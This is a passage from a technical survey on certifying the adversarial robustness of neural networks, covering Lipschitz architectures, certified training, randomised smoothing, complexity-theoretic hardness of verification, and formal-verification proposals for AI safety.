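Image classifiers usually also contain convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around at the edges, preserves length only if one of its weights is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. Such a convolution just shifts the image and may flip its sign. Their network, LipNeXt, therefore has no convolutions. It shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of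 the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged.

Attention, the central operation of transformers, isn't Lipschitz. It multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its slope can grow without limit as the input grows. 1-Lipschitz substitutes exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A certificate from one forward pass

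With more than two classes, the certificate has to account for two scores moving at once. Suppose the whole score vector is 1-Lipschitz under l2. If the input changes by δ, the scores change by a vector Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖. The margin of class c over class j then changes by Δ_c − Δ_j, which is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has one entry of 1, one entry of −1 and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the margin falls by at most √2 ‖δ‖. Therefore

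certified radius = margin / √2,

where the margin is the one over the closest rival. This 1/√2 is the factor of about 0.71 given earlier for l2. If the output matrix has orthonormal rows, the difference of any two rows also has length √2, so bounding that difference directly gives the same radius.

For example, if the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the certified radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35. Computing it takes only the scores from one forward pass. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 is enough to reduce that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

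The training loss has to favor such margins. Certifying a radius ε requires a margin greater than √2 ε. One option is the loss max(0, √2 ε − margin), which is zero once the image is certified. Another option is to subtract √2 ε from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss, so that an image counts as well classified only if the correct class wins by more than √2 ε. The GloRo method adds an extra class whose score is the rival class's score plus √2 ε. The network certifies an image exactly when this extra class doesn't have the highest score.

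The table gives l2 results reported by Hu and colleagues, with accuracies in per cent. LiResNet is trained with a penalty on an estimate of each block's Lipschitz constant, LiResNet++ is its successor, and BRONet uses orthogonal convolutions built with Fourier transforms. "Generated" means the training set also included images produced by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Test images | Training data | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
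|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | CIFAR-10 | Original | 36/255 | 81.0 | 69.8 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | CIFAR-10 | Original | 36/255 | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| BRONet | 68 million | CIFAR-10 | Generated | 36/255 | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | CIFAR-10 | Generated | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | CIFAR-10 | Generated | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | ImageNet | Generated | 36/255 | 49.0 | 38.3 |
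| BRONet | 86 million | ImageNet | Generated | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | ImageNet | Original | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | ImageNet | Original | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | ImageNet | Original | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

A radius of 36/255, about 0.14, allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 0.65 levels each.

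Much of LipNeXt's advantage on ImageNet may come from its size. At radius 1, it has about 40 times as many parameters as the LiResNet it beats by 8 points. At 36/255, BRONet comes within half a point of it with less than a twentieth of the parameters, although BRONet had the advantage of training on generated images. LipNeXt does show that 1-Lipschitz networks keep improving as they get larger. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, doubling the width twice raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2% and then to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

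All these networks certify fewer images than they classify correctly, and training them to certify a larger radius lowers their clean accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for the small radius but 41.0% when trained for radius 1. Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks with penalised product bounds were not expressive enough, because their certificates were about as weak on training images as on new ones. By 2026, the amount of training data partly limited results on CIFAR-10. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Generated images help, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

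Orthogonal layers used to take a lot of computation to train, but designers have reduced the amount. *Orthogonium* (2026) claims that the layers in its software library are about 10% slower than unconstrained convolutions on ImageNet.

A certificate also depends on how the program computes the norms. For layers that aren't exactly orthogonal, the program must estimate the operator norm. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives too small a value for L and too large a radius. Other methods, such as Gram iteration, approach the norm from above and avoid this error. Brau and colleagues report that the developers of a formally verified certifier found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, a model received certificates at radius 1.58 for 98.42% of MNIST test images, although adversarial examples existed within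 that distance.

### Training with the verifier's own bound

A designer can also train an ordinary ReLU network so that a verifier's bounds on it are tight. This approach, called certified training, is most common for the l-infinity norm.

The simplest version uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron over the whole ball. At the output, IBP gives a lower limit on the correct class's margin over each rival. The training loss uses these limits in place of the actual margins, so it is an upper bound on the loss any attack in the ball could cause. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise these limits.

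IBP is looser than the line bounds of Fast-Lin and CROWN, yet networks trained with it usually do better. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter bounds make the loss depend less continuously on the weights, which makes it harder to minimise.

Training on IBP alone reduces clean accuracy, so newer methods combine it with adversarial training, which computes the loss at an example found by an attack. This loss can underestimate the worst case because a stronger attack may exist, while the IBP loss overestimates it, so these methods use a weighted average of the two. The average is not a valid bound, but this does no harm because a complete verifier checks the trained network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents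 one such method, CC-Dist, which on CIFAR-10 gives the IBP bounds a weight of 0.01 for a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 for 8/255.

Both CC-Dist and AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, also train the network to imitate a teacher, a network with the same architecture that has had only adversarial training. The student and teacher resist attacks about equally well, but certified training makes the student much easier to verify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's teacher classified 73.3% of images correctly under attack, and the student 70.7%. On the first 500 test images, the verifier could certify only 1.2% for the teacher and 64.4% for the student.

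ReLU stability is a more direct way to help the verifier. If a ReLU stays on or off throughout the ball, the verifier does not have to split it. One method, IBP-R, adds a penalty to the adversarial loss. For a ReLU whose argument ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the penalty is proportional to

u · |l|.

The penalty is twice the area of the triangle between the ReLU's graph and its upper line. It falls to zero when either limit on the ReLU's input reaches zero, so training pushes each ReLU toward being always on or always off. An input between −1 and 3 has a penalty of 3, while one between −0.1 and 3.9 has a penalty of 0.39, although both intervals have width 4. De Palma measured 79.6% clean accuracy and 60.8% certified accuracy for IBP-R on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. He left it out of the comparison at 8/255 because it performs much worse there.

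The next table gives l-infinity results in per cent. CC-Dist's figures are averages over six training runs. SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, is a 1-Lipschitz architecture for l-infinity, not a ReLU network.

| Method | Test images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.6 | 64.4 |
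| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.7 | 56.9 |
| IBP alone | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.8 | 40.4 |
| CC-Dist | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.6 | 14.1 |

At radius 8/255, the newer methods have better clean accuracy than IBP alone but almost the same certified accuracy. CC-Dist's networks classify 36.4% of images correctly under attack, so a perfect verifier could add at most 1.4 points to their certified accuracy, and loose verification is not the main reason for the lack of improvement. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius, since SortNet does clearly better. His figures may be slightly too high, because he followed common practice and tuned the training settings on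 the evaluation images.

Certification takes far longer here than with a 1-Lipschitz network. De Palma allowed the verifier up to 600 seconds per image, and the evaluation on the small ImageNet images took about 12 days.

### Voting under random noise

Randomised smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the original network, rather than the network itself. Given any base classifier and a noise level σ, the smoothed classifier assigns an input x to the class that the base classifier chooses most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of x.

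Suppose the base classifier chooses class A with probability p under this noise. If the input moves by a distance r, how far can p fall? Consider the set of all inputs that the base classifier assigns to A. Among all sets with probability p, a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the move loses the most. If the boundary is at distance t from x, then p = Φ(t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the move, the probability is Φ((t − r)/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as r < t. The certified radius is therefore

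σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is 0.5 · 2.33 ≈ 1.16. Brau and colleagues express the same fact by showing that the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. The certificate doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for transformers and for networks of any size. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because the radius applies to the smoothed classifier and doesn't bound r0 for the base network.

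No practical method computes p exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it. It guesses the most likely class from a first batch of noisy copies, then uses a second, larger batch to compute a lower confidence limit on that class's probability. If the limit is above 1/2, it replaces p in the formula. Otherwise the procedure abstains. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and a stated error rate of 0.1% means that the probability of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each image.

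The number of samples limits the radius that smoothing can certify. If the true probability is p, all n noisy copies get class A with probability pⁿ. At an error rate of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote only proves that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). This gives a radius of at most 1.3σ with 64 samples, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. Even a base classifier that always returns the same class, and so has an infinite robustness radius, cannot get a larger certified radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that standard smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified 69.0% of MNIST images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1. The sample limit explains such a sudden drop, since even 100,000 samples certify a radius of at most 0.95 at this noise level.

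Certificates can be useless when they are based on very few samples. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) tested a smoothed CIFAR-10 network that had to return a set of classes guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, even under attack. With 64 samples, the network returned all ten classes for every test image.

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because a certificate may be false and each one takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes. Because certification takes so much computation, most evaluations cover at most 1,000 images. The first objection is easier to answer. When all n samples vote for the same class, the certificate depends on the error rate α through α^(1/n), which stays the same if α is squared and n is doubled. Lowering the error rate from one in a thousand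 to one in a million therefore only doubles the number of samples needed for the same certificate, but each certificate still takes many forward passes.

A larger σ allows larger radii, but the base classifier then has to recognise much noisier images. With σ = 0.5, the noise typically moves a 224 × 224 pixel photograph by about 194 in the l2 norm. Designers therefore remove the noise with a diffusion model first, which lets them use a standard classifier without retraining it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this method with a classifier that has a clean accuracy of 88.6% on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues introduced the combination in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) and reported a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5. LipNeXt (2026) reached 41.2% at a radius less than a third as large. Smoothing thus certifies far more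 ImageNet images, but it needs many more forward passes and has a small chance of error.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives weak l-infinity guarantees in high dimensions. If each of d coordinates changes by ε, the l2 distance is ε√d, so an l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d. For R = 0.5, that radius is about 2.3 pixel levels out of 255 on a CIFAR-10 image but only a third of a level on a 224 × 224 photograph. The same conversion applies to orthogonal networks, and De Palma notes that both methods work best for l2.

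For l-infinity guarantees, designers therefore usually choose certified training or an architecture such as SortNet. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 108/255 is 55.8%, and that radius covers l-infinity changes of up to 1.9/255. AD-CERT reaches 65.1% certified accuracy for l-infinity changes of up to 2/255. Converting from l-infinity to l2 is even less favourable, because an l-infinity radius of 2/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 2/255.

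## What worst-case hardness implies for trained networks, attackers and claims of robustness

A certified radius is a proved lower bound on r0, so it remains valid regardless of the hardness theorems. The theorems do rule out concluding, in general, that a network is fragile because its certified radius is small.

Unless P = NP, no efficient certifier has an approximation ratio of 10 for all ReLU networks. With such a ratio, a certified radius of 0.01 would prove that r0 is at most 0.1. For the classifiers h(x) − 1 from the section on the radius, r0 is R if a graph has no cut of positive weight and at most 1 if it has one. The gap argument shows that, unless P = NP, any efficient and valid certifier returns 1 or less for some of these classifiers whose true radius is R, and R can be a million. Similarly, a certified accuracy of 60% does not show how many of the remaining images have an adversarial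 example nearby.

### Short proofs of fragility, long proofs of robustness

An adversarial example is a short proof that a network is fragile at an input. Checking the opposite claim, that no adversarial example lies within distance r, is a problem in coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Marro and Lombardi deduce from their NP-completeness theorem that this problem is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class.

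If NP ≠ coNP, as most researchers believe, then no proof system has a short proof of robustness, meaning one of polynomial length, for every robust network. A proof system is any fast program that checks proposed proofs and never accepts a proof of a false claim. If some proof system had short proofs for all robust networks, robustness would be in NP. Since every problem in coNP reduces to robustness, all of coNP would then be in NP too, and the two classes would be equal.

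NP ≠ coNP is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP. But the conclusion holds however anyone searches for the proof, since a better search method may find the shortest proof sooner but can't make it shorter.

For each proof system, there are networks whose robustness has no short proof in that system. Any such network has a short proof in a larger system that adds its robustness as an axiom, and if the axiom is true, the larger system still proves nothing false. The theorem therefore does not identify any network whose robustness lacks a short proof in every system.

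Every robust ReLU network has a proof of its robustness, but the proof may be very long. For each activation pattern, the linear program that searches for an adversarial example has no solution, so some weighted sum of its constraints gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. This sum is a short proof for that pattern. Repeating this for every pattern of N ReLUs gives a proof with up to 2^N cases. A complete verifier's record of its search is a proof of this type, and it can be far shorter when one bound rules out adversarial examples for many patterns at once. For the three-vertex function |x_1 − x_2| − |x_1 − x_3| − |x_2 − x_3|, two cases were enough.

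By the gap argument, rough claims about the radius can also lack short proofs. Suppose that, for the classifiers h(x) − 1 with R equal to a million, every true claim that r0 is greater than 1 had a short proof. Then every true claim that a graph has no positive cut would have one too. Deciding whether a graph has no positive cut is coNP-complete, so unless NP = coNP, every proof system leaves some networks with a radius of a million without a short proof that the radius exceeds 1.

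Whether claims about the Lipschitz constant L have short proofs depends on the number of layers. Some 3-layer networks with L = 1/R have no short proof that L is below 1, again unless NP = coNP. With one hidden layer, however, the sum of slope changes gives a short proof of an upper bound of at most (2n + 1)L, so claims with that much slack always have short proofs. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that exact claims do not always have them, even when the claim is only about growth from a single point. Its reduction from 3-SAT gives a network that is 0 at the centre of the unit cube and reaches its maximum on the boundary. That maximum is a known number n if the formula is satisfiable and at most n − 1 otherwise. The boundary is at l-infinity distance 1/2 from the centre, so the output grows at a rate of 2n in the first case and at most 2n − 2 in the second. Proving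 that the rate never exceeds 2n − 1 therefore means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable.

### Are the hard networks artificial?

Researchers build the networks in these proofs by hand. Marro and Lombardi say they choose theirs without considering how likely such networks are to arise in natural settings. A theorem about networks that encode formulas does not show that a network trained on photographs is hard to verify.

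Exact solvers often do much better than the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis observe this of mixed-integer solvers in general, and Marro and Lombardi measured it on nine small classifiers of MNIST digits and nine of CIFAR-10 photographs, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. On average, the solver found the nearest adversarial example, and proved that it was the nearest, for about 88% of the digits and 84% of the photographs. It did this without checking every conceivable pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, which no computer could do for even 100 ReLUs.

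But these networks were small, and a third of them were trained in ways meant to make verification easier. Without such training, verification can fail almost completely. For example, De Palma's adversarially trained teacher network resisted attacks on most test images, but the verifier could certify hardly any. We can't tell from this result whether the images that were neither successfully attacked nor certified lacked short proofs, had adversarial examples that the attack missed, or needed a better verifier.

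No theorem establishes how hard these problems are on average for trained networks. Such a theorem would need a probability distribution over the networks that training produces, which depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm. Marro and Lombardi list results for special cases, some showing that a problem is easy and others that it is hard. For classifiers that take the sign of a quadratic polynomial, Awasthi and colleagues (2019) gave an efficient algorithm that either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. But Degwekar and colleagues (2019) constructed classification tasks for which learning a classifier with 99% robust accuracy is as hard as a standard problem in cryptography. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can build a network whose fragility no efficient test can detect.

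Nor does ordinary behaviour guarantee that a network is easy to verify. This follows from the SAT network F, which reaches 1/2 at a corner of the unit cube if a formula is satisfiable and stays at or below −1/2 on the cube otherwise. Let g be the margin of a trained network that is known to be robust on an l-infinity ball. Rescale the ball to the unit cube, clip each coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, and call the result z(x). Now change the margin to

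g(x) − K · max(0, F(z(x))),

with K large. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the added term is always zero, and the new network computes exactly the same function as the trained one. If the formula is satisfiable, the margin falls by K/2 at some corner of the ball, and the decision flips there. Deciding whether the new network is still robust on the ball is therefore coNP-hard. When only one assignment in 2^100 satisfies the formula, random testing in the ball has practically no chance of finding it.

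Training is unlikely to produce such a term by accident, but a supplier could add one on purpose, so the worst case matters most when the tester doesn't trust whoever built the network. A valid certifier would then at worst refuse a certificate, while a tester who took failed attacks as evidence of robustness could approve a fragile network.

Restricting the inputs doesn't avoid the hard cases either, so Froese and colleagues conclude that tractable cases need very specific assumptions about the network itself.

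### Does hardness protect the defender?

Finding adversarial examples is NP-hard, and Marro and Lombardi prove that training a network to resist them is Σ2P-hard. An attacker asks whether there is an input near x that gets a different decision. A defender who trains the network asks whether there are weights for which every input near x gets the same decision. Σ2P is the class of problems with this form, "there is" followed by "for every". Even an algorithm that could solve any NP problem in a single step might still have to search for the weights. Most researchers believe that Σ2P contains problems harder than any in NP.

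Their proof starts from a formula in two groups of variables. It turns one group into the weights of a ReLU classifier and the other into its inputs, so that finding robust weights means choosing values for the first group that work for every choice of the second. A single training input is enough to make the problem Σ2P-complete. The problem has to limit which weights are valid, because setting all of them to zero gives a constant classifier, which is perfectly robust and useless. (The paper's formula asks for weights whose validity implies robustness, which any invalid weights would satisfy. The theorem makes sense only if the weights must be both valid and robust.)

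In practice, heuristic attacks work well. On the images for which the exact solver finished, the nearest adversarial example found by a pool of seven attacks was on average 4.1% farther away than the true nearest one for digits and 2.2% farther for photographs. The difference was less than one pixel level out of 255 for 80% of the digits and 98% of the photographs. A faster version of the attacks did about equally well and took about 8 hours on a desktop computer, while the full study with the exact solver used about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. The comparison leaves out the 12% of digits and 16% of photographs that the solver could not finish, where the attacks may have done worse.

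NP-hardness doesn't prevent attackers from finding adversarial examples, because it implies only that each efficient attack misses examples on some networks. A real attacker needs one example on one network, doesn't have to prove it is the nearest, and can try another input if the search fails. Cryptography, by contrast, relies on problems believed to be hard for almost every random key. Garg and colleagues (2020), whom Marro and Lombardi cite, use this kind of hardness for defence by requiring every input to carry a valid digital signature. The protection comes from the signature scheme and would work even if the network were easy to analyse.

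Marro and Lombardi also suggest that their theorem explains why attackers have broken so many published defences, such as defensive distillation and several detectors of adversarial examples. A worst-case theorem cannot show why those particular defences failed. The paper also mentions simpler advantages for the attacker, who can query the network to learn about it and concentrate on one input, while the defender must protect many inputs without losing much accuracy.

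A defence that runs when the network is used can reverse the asymmetry. The paper's example, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every input and flags the input if any point within ε of it is classified differently. If an attacker moves x to a differently classified x′ at a distance of at most ε, x is itself an adversarial example for x′, so Counter-Attack flags x′. To get past the check, the attacker has to go farther than ε and find a misclassified input whose entire ε-ball gets the same decision. Finding such an input is Σ2P-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard.

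Counter-Attack requires an exact search for every input. It also flags legitimate inputs near a decision boundary, so it needs a network that is already fairly robust. If a heuristic attack replaces the exact search, every flag is still correct, but the defence may miss some fragile inputs. A certified lower bound catches every fragile input but may also flag robust ones. The extra hardness is again only worst-case. The Counter-Attack paper predicts that fooling the defence is easy in practice if the attacker may move the input much farther than ε.

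### Architectures beyond ReLU networks

A hardness theorem for ReLU networks also applies to every class that contains them. Transformers with ReLU feed-forward layers and no normalisation are one such class, because setting the attention layers' value weights to zero turns attention off and leaves ordinary ReLU layers. Classes that exclude the hard networks, such as input convex networks, need their own analysis.

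Smooth activations do not remove the hardness. The softplus function

ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β

is smooth and exceeds max(0, z) by at most ln 2 / β. The SAT network has N = 2n + m ReLUs, each with an output weight of 1 or −1, so replacing them all with softplus units changes F by at most N ln 2 / β. If β is above 1.4N, this is less than 1/2, and the sign of F still reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. This is consistent with the efficient method of Sinha and colleagues for smooth networks. The penalty on perturbation size that their method requires grows with the curvature of the loss, and the curvature of these softplus units reaches β/4. A closer imitation of a ReLU therefore allows the method to cover only smaller perturbations.

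Networks that repeatedly take their own output as their next input can be harder to verify than any feed-forward network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that four ReLUs per layer are enough for this. Approximating the worst output over T steps within a fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard if T is at most comparable to the input size. If T is written in binary, so that 30 digits can stand for a billion steps, the problem is NEXP-hard, which means no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it even if P = NP. Without a limit on T, no algorithm can solve it. The paper extends the hardness to common smooth activations with two more units per layer, even if the verifier may give either answer in borderline cases.

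Standard dot-product attention, as mentioned earlier, has no global Lipschitz constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove this for every lp norm with p ≥ 1. In the simplest case, the input is a sequence of numbers x_1, …, x_N. Output i is a weighted average of these numbers, in which x_j has a weight proportional to e^(a x_i x_j) for a fixed a. At x_i = 0 all weights are equal, and the slope of output i with respect to x_i is

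a · Var(x) + 1/N,

where Var(x) is the variance of the sequence. A small change in x_i shifts weight from one end of the sequence to the other, and this moves the average farther if the numbers are more spread out. With a = 1, the sequence (0, 10, −10) has a slope of 67 and the sequence (0, 100, −100) has one of 6,667. Since the variance has no upper limit, neither does the slope.

Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers the lack of a global constant insignificant in practice, because real inputs come from a finite set, which is bounded. But a finite constant can still be too large for a useful certificate, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* notes that the known bounds grow with input size and sequence length N. Kim and colleagues propose replacing the product x_i x_j with a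 negative squared distance. If the layer also uses the same weights for queries and keys, its l-infinity constant is finite over all inputs and grows at most like log N.

A transformer's robustness radius is well defined even without a global Lipschitz constant L. Robustness can't then be certified by dividing the margin by L, but local bounds and randomised smoothing can still be used.

### Networks that do not yet exist

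Complexity theorems concern infinite families of networks. For one fixed network and input, r0 is a single number that a one-line program can print, although finding that number may be difficult. Unless P = NP, no algorithm, including any that AI systems discover in the future, can efficiently and accurately certify all ReLU networks, but the theorems don't rule out a certificate for a particular one.

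Some arguments about AI safety blur this difference. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and fast at once. A sound procedure never certifies a bad system, and a complete one never rejects a good system. For ReLU networks, this result follows from NP-hardness, but Agarwal notes that any two of the properties can be achieved together. A fast, sound procedure could therefore still certify some systems, which makes the paper's title stronger than its result.

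Agarwal also claims a separate statistical barrier that would remain even if P = NP, but it applies only to black-box testing. She argues that a fast procedure can query a system at only finitely many inputs. Her example is a classifier that outputs 1 when its input exceeds θ and counts as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05. No finite set of queries can always settle whether it is aligned, but a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Verifiers of neural networks read the weights, and if P = NP, such a verifier could efficiently decide the robustness of every ReLU network.

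*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviours above some level of complexity, and recommends that each decision come with its own proof. For ReLU networks on a ball, the obstacle is instead computing time, because a complete verifier can always determine whether the network is robust if it runs long enough. The succinct proof systems that the paper mentions can make a long proof quick to check, but someone still has to carry out the long computation first.

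Several safety proposals rely on proofs for particular systems. *Provably safe systems* (2023) suggests letting a powerful AI search for the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one and the checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. This could help when a short proof exists but is hard to find. It doesn't help with a network whose shortest proof is astronomically long, but an AI that also designs the system could avoid such networks.

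*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee. The paper accepts that formal proofs are often hard to produce, even for simple programs, so it suggests weaker guarantees as a fallback, such as an upper limit on the probability of failure. It also allows the verifier to check a single output of an AI instead of the AI itself, which can be far easier than proving a claim about all inputs. Omohundro, who advocates provable safety, agreed in an online discussion that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. He proposes verified "gatekeepers" that stand between a neural network and its actions in the world.

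Critics mostly object to the model of the world that formal guarantees rely on, rather than to the difficulty of computing them. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that a formal guarantee only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality, and would rather work on specific threats directly. Sceptics also point out that today's drones and DNA synthesisers lack such proofs, although the proofs would be valuable. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* replies that the proposals include much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

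Control engineering is a middle case, because much of the model comes from physics. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed VerSAILLE, which combines existing results from control theory with neural network verifiers to prove that a given neural controller is safe for an unlimited time. Worst-case hardness doesn't prevent this, since the method only has to succeed on that controller. The guarantee still depends on how well the equations describe the machine.

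A robustness certificate for an image classifier relies on a similar assumption, with the norm ball in place of the equations. A slight rotation of a photograph can change many pixels by large amounts and move it far outside the ball, where even a perfect certificate provides no guarantee.
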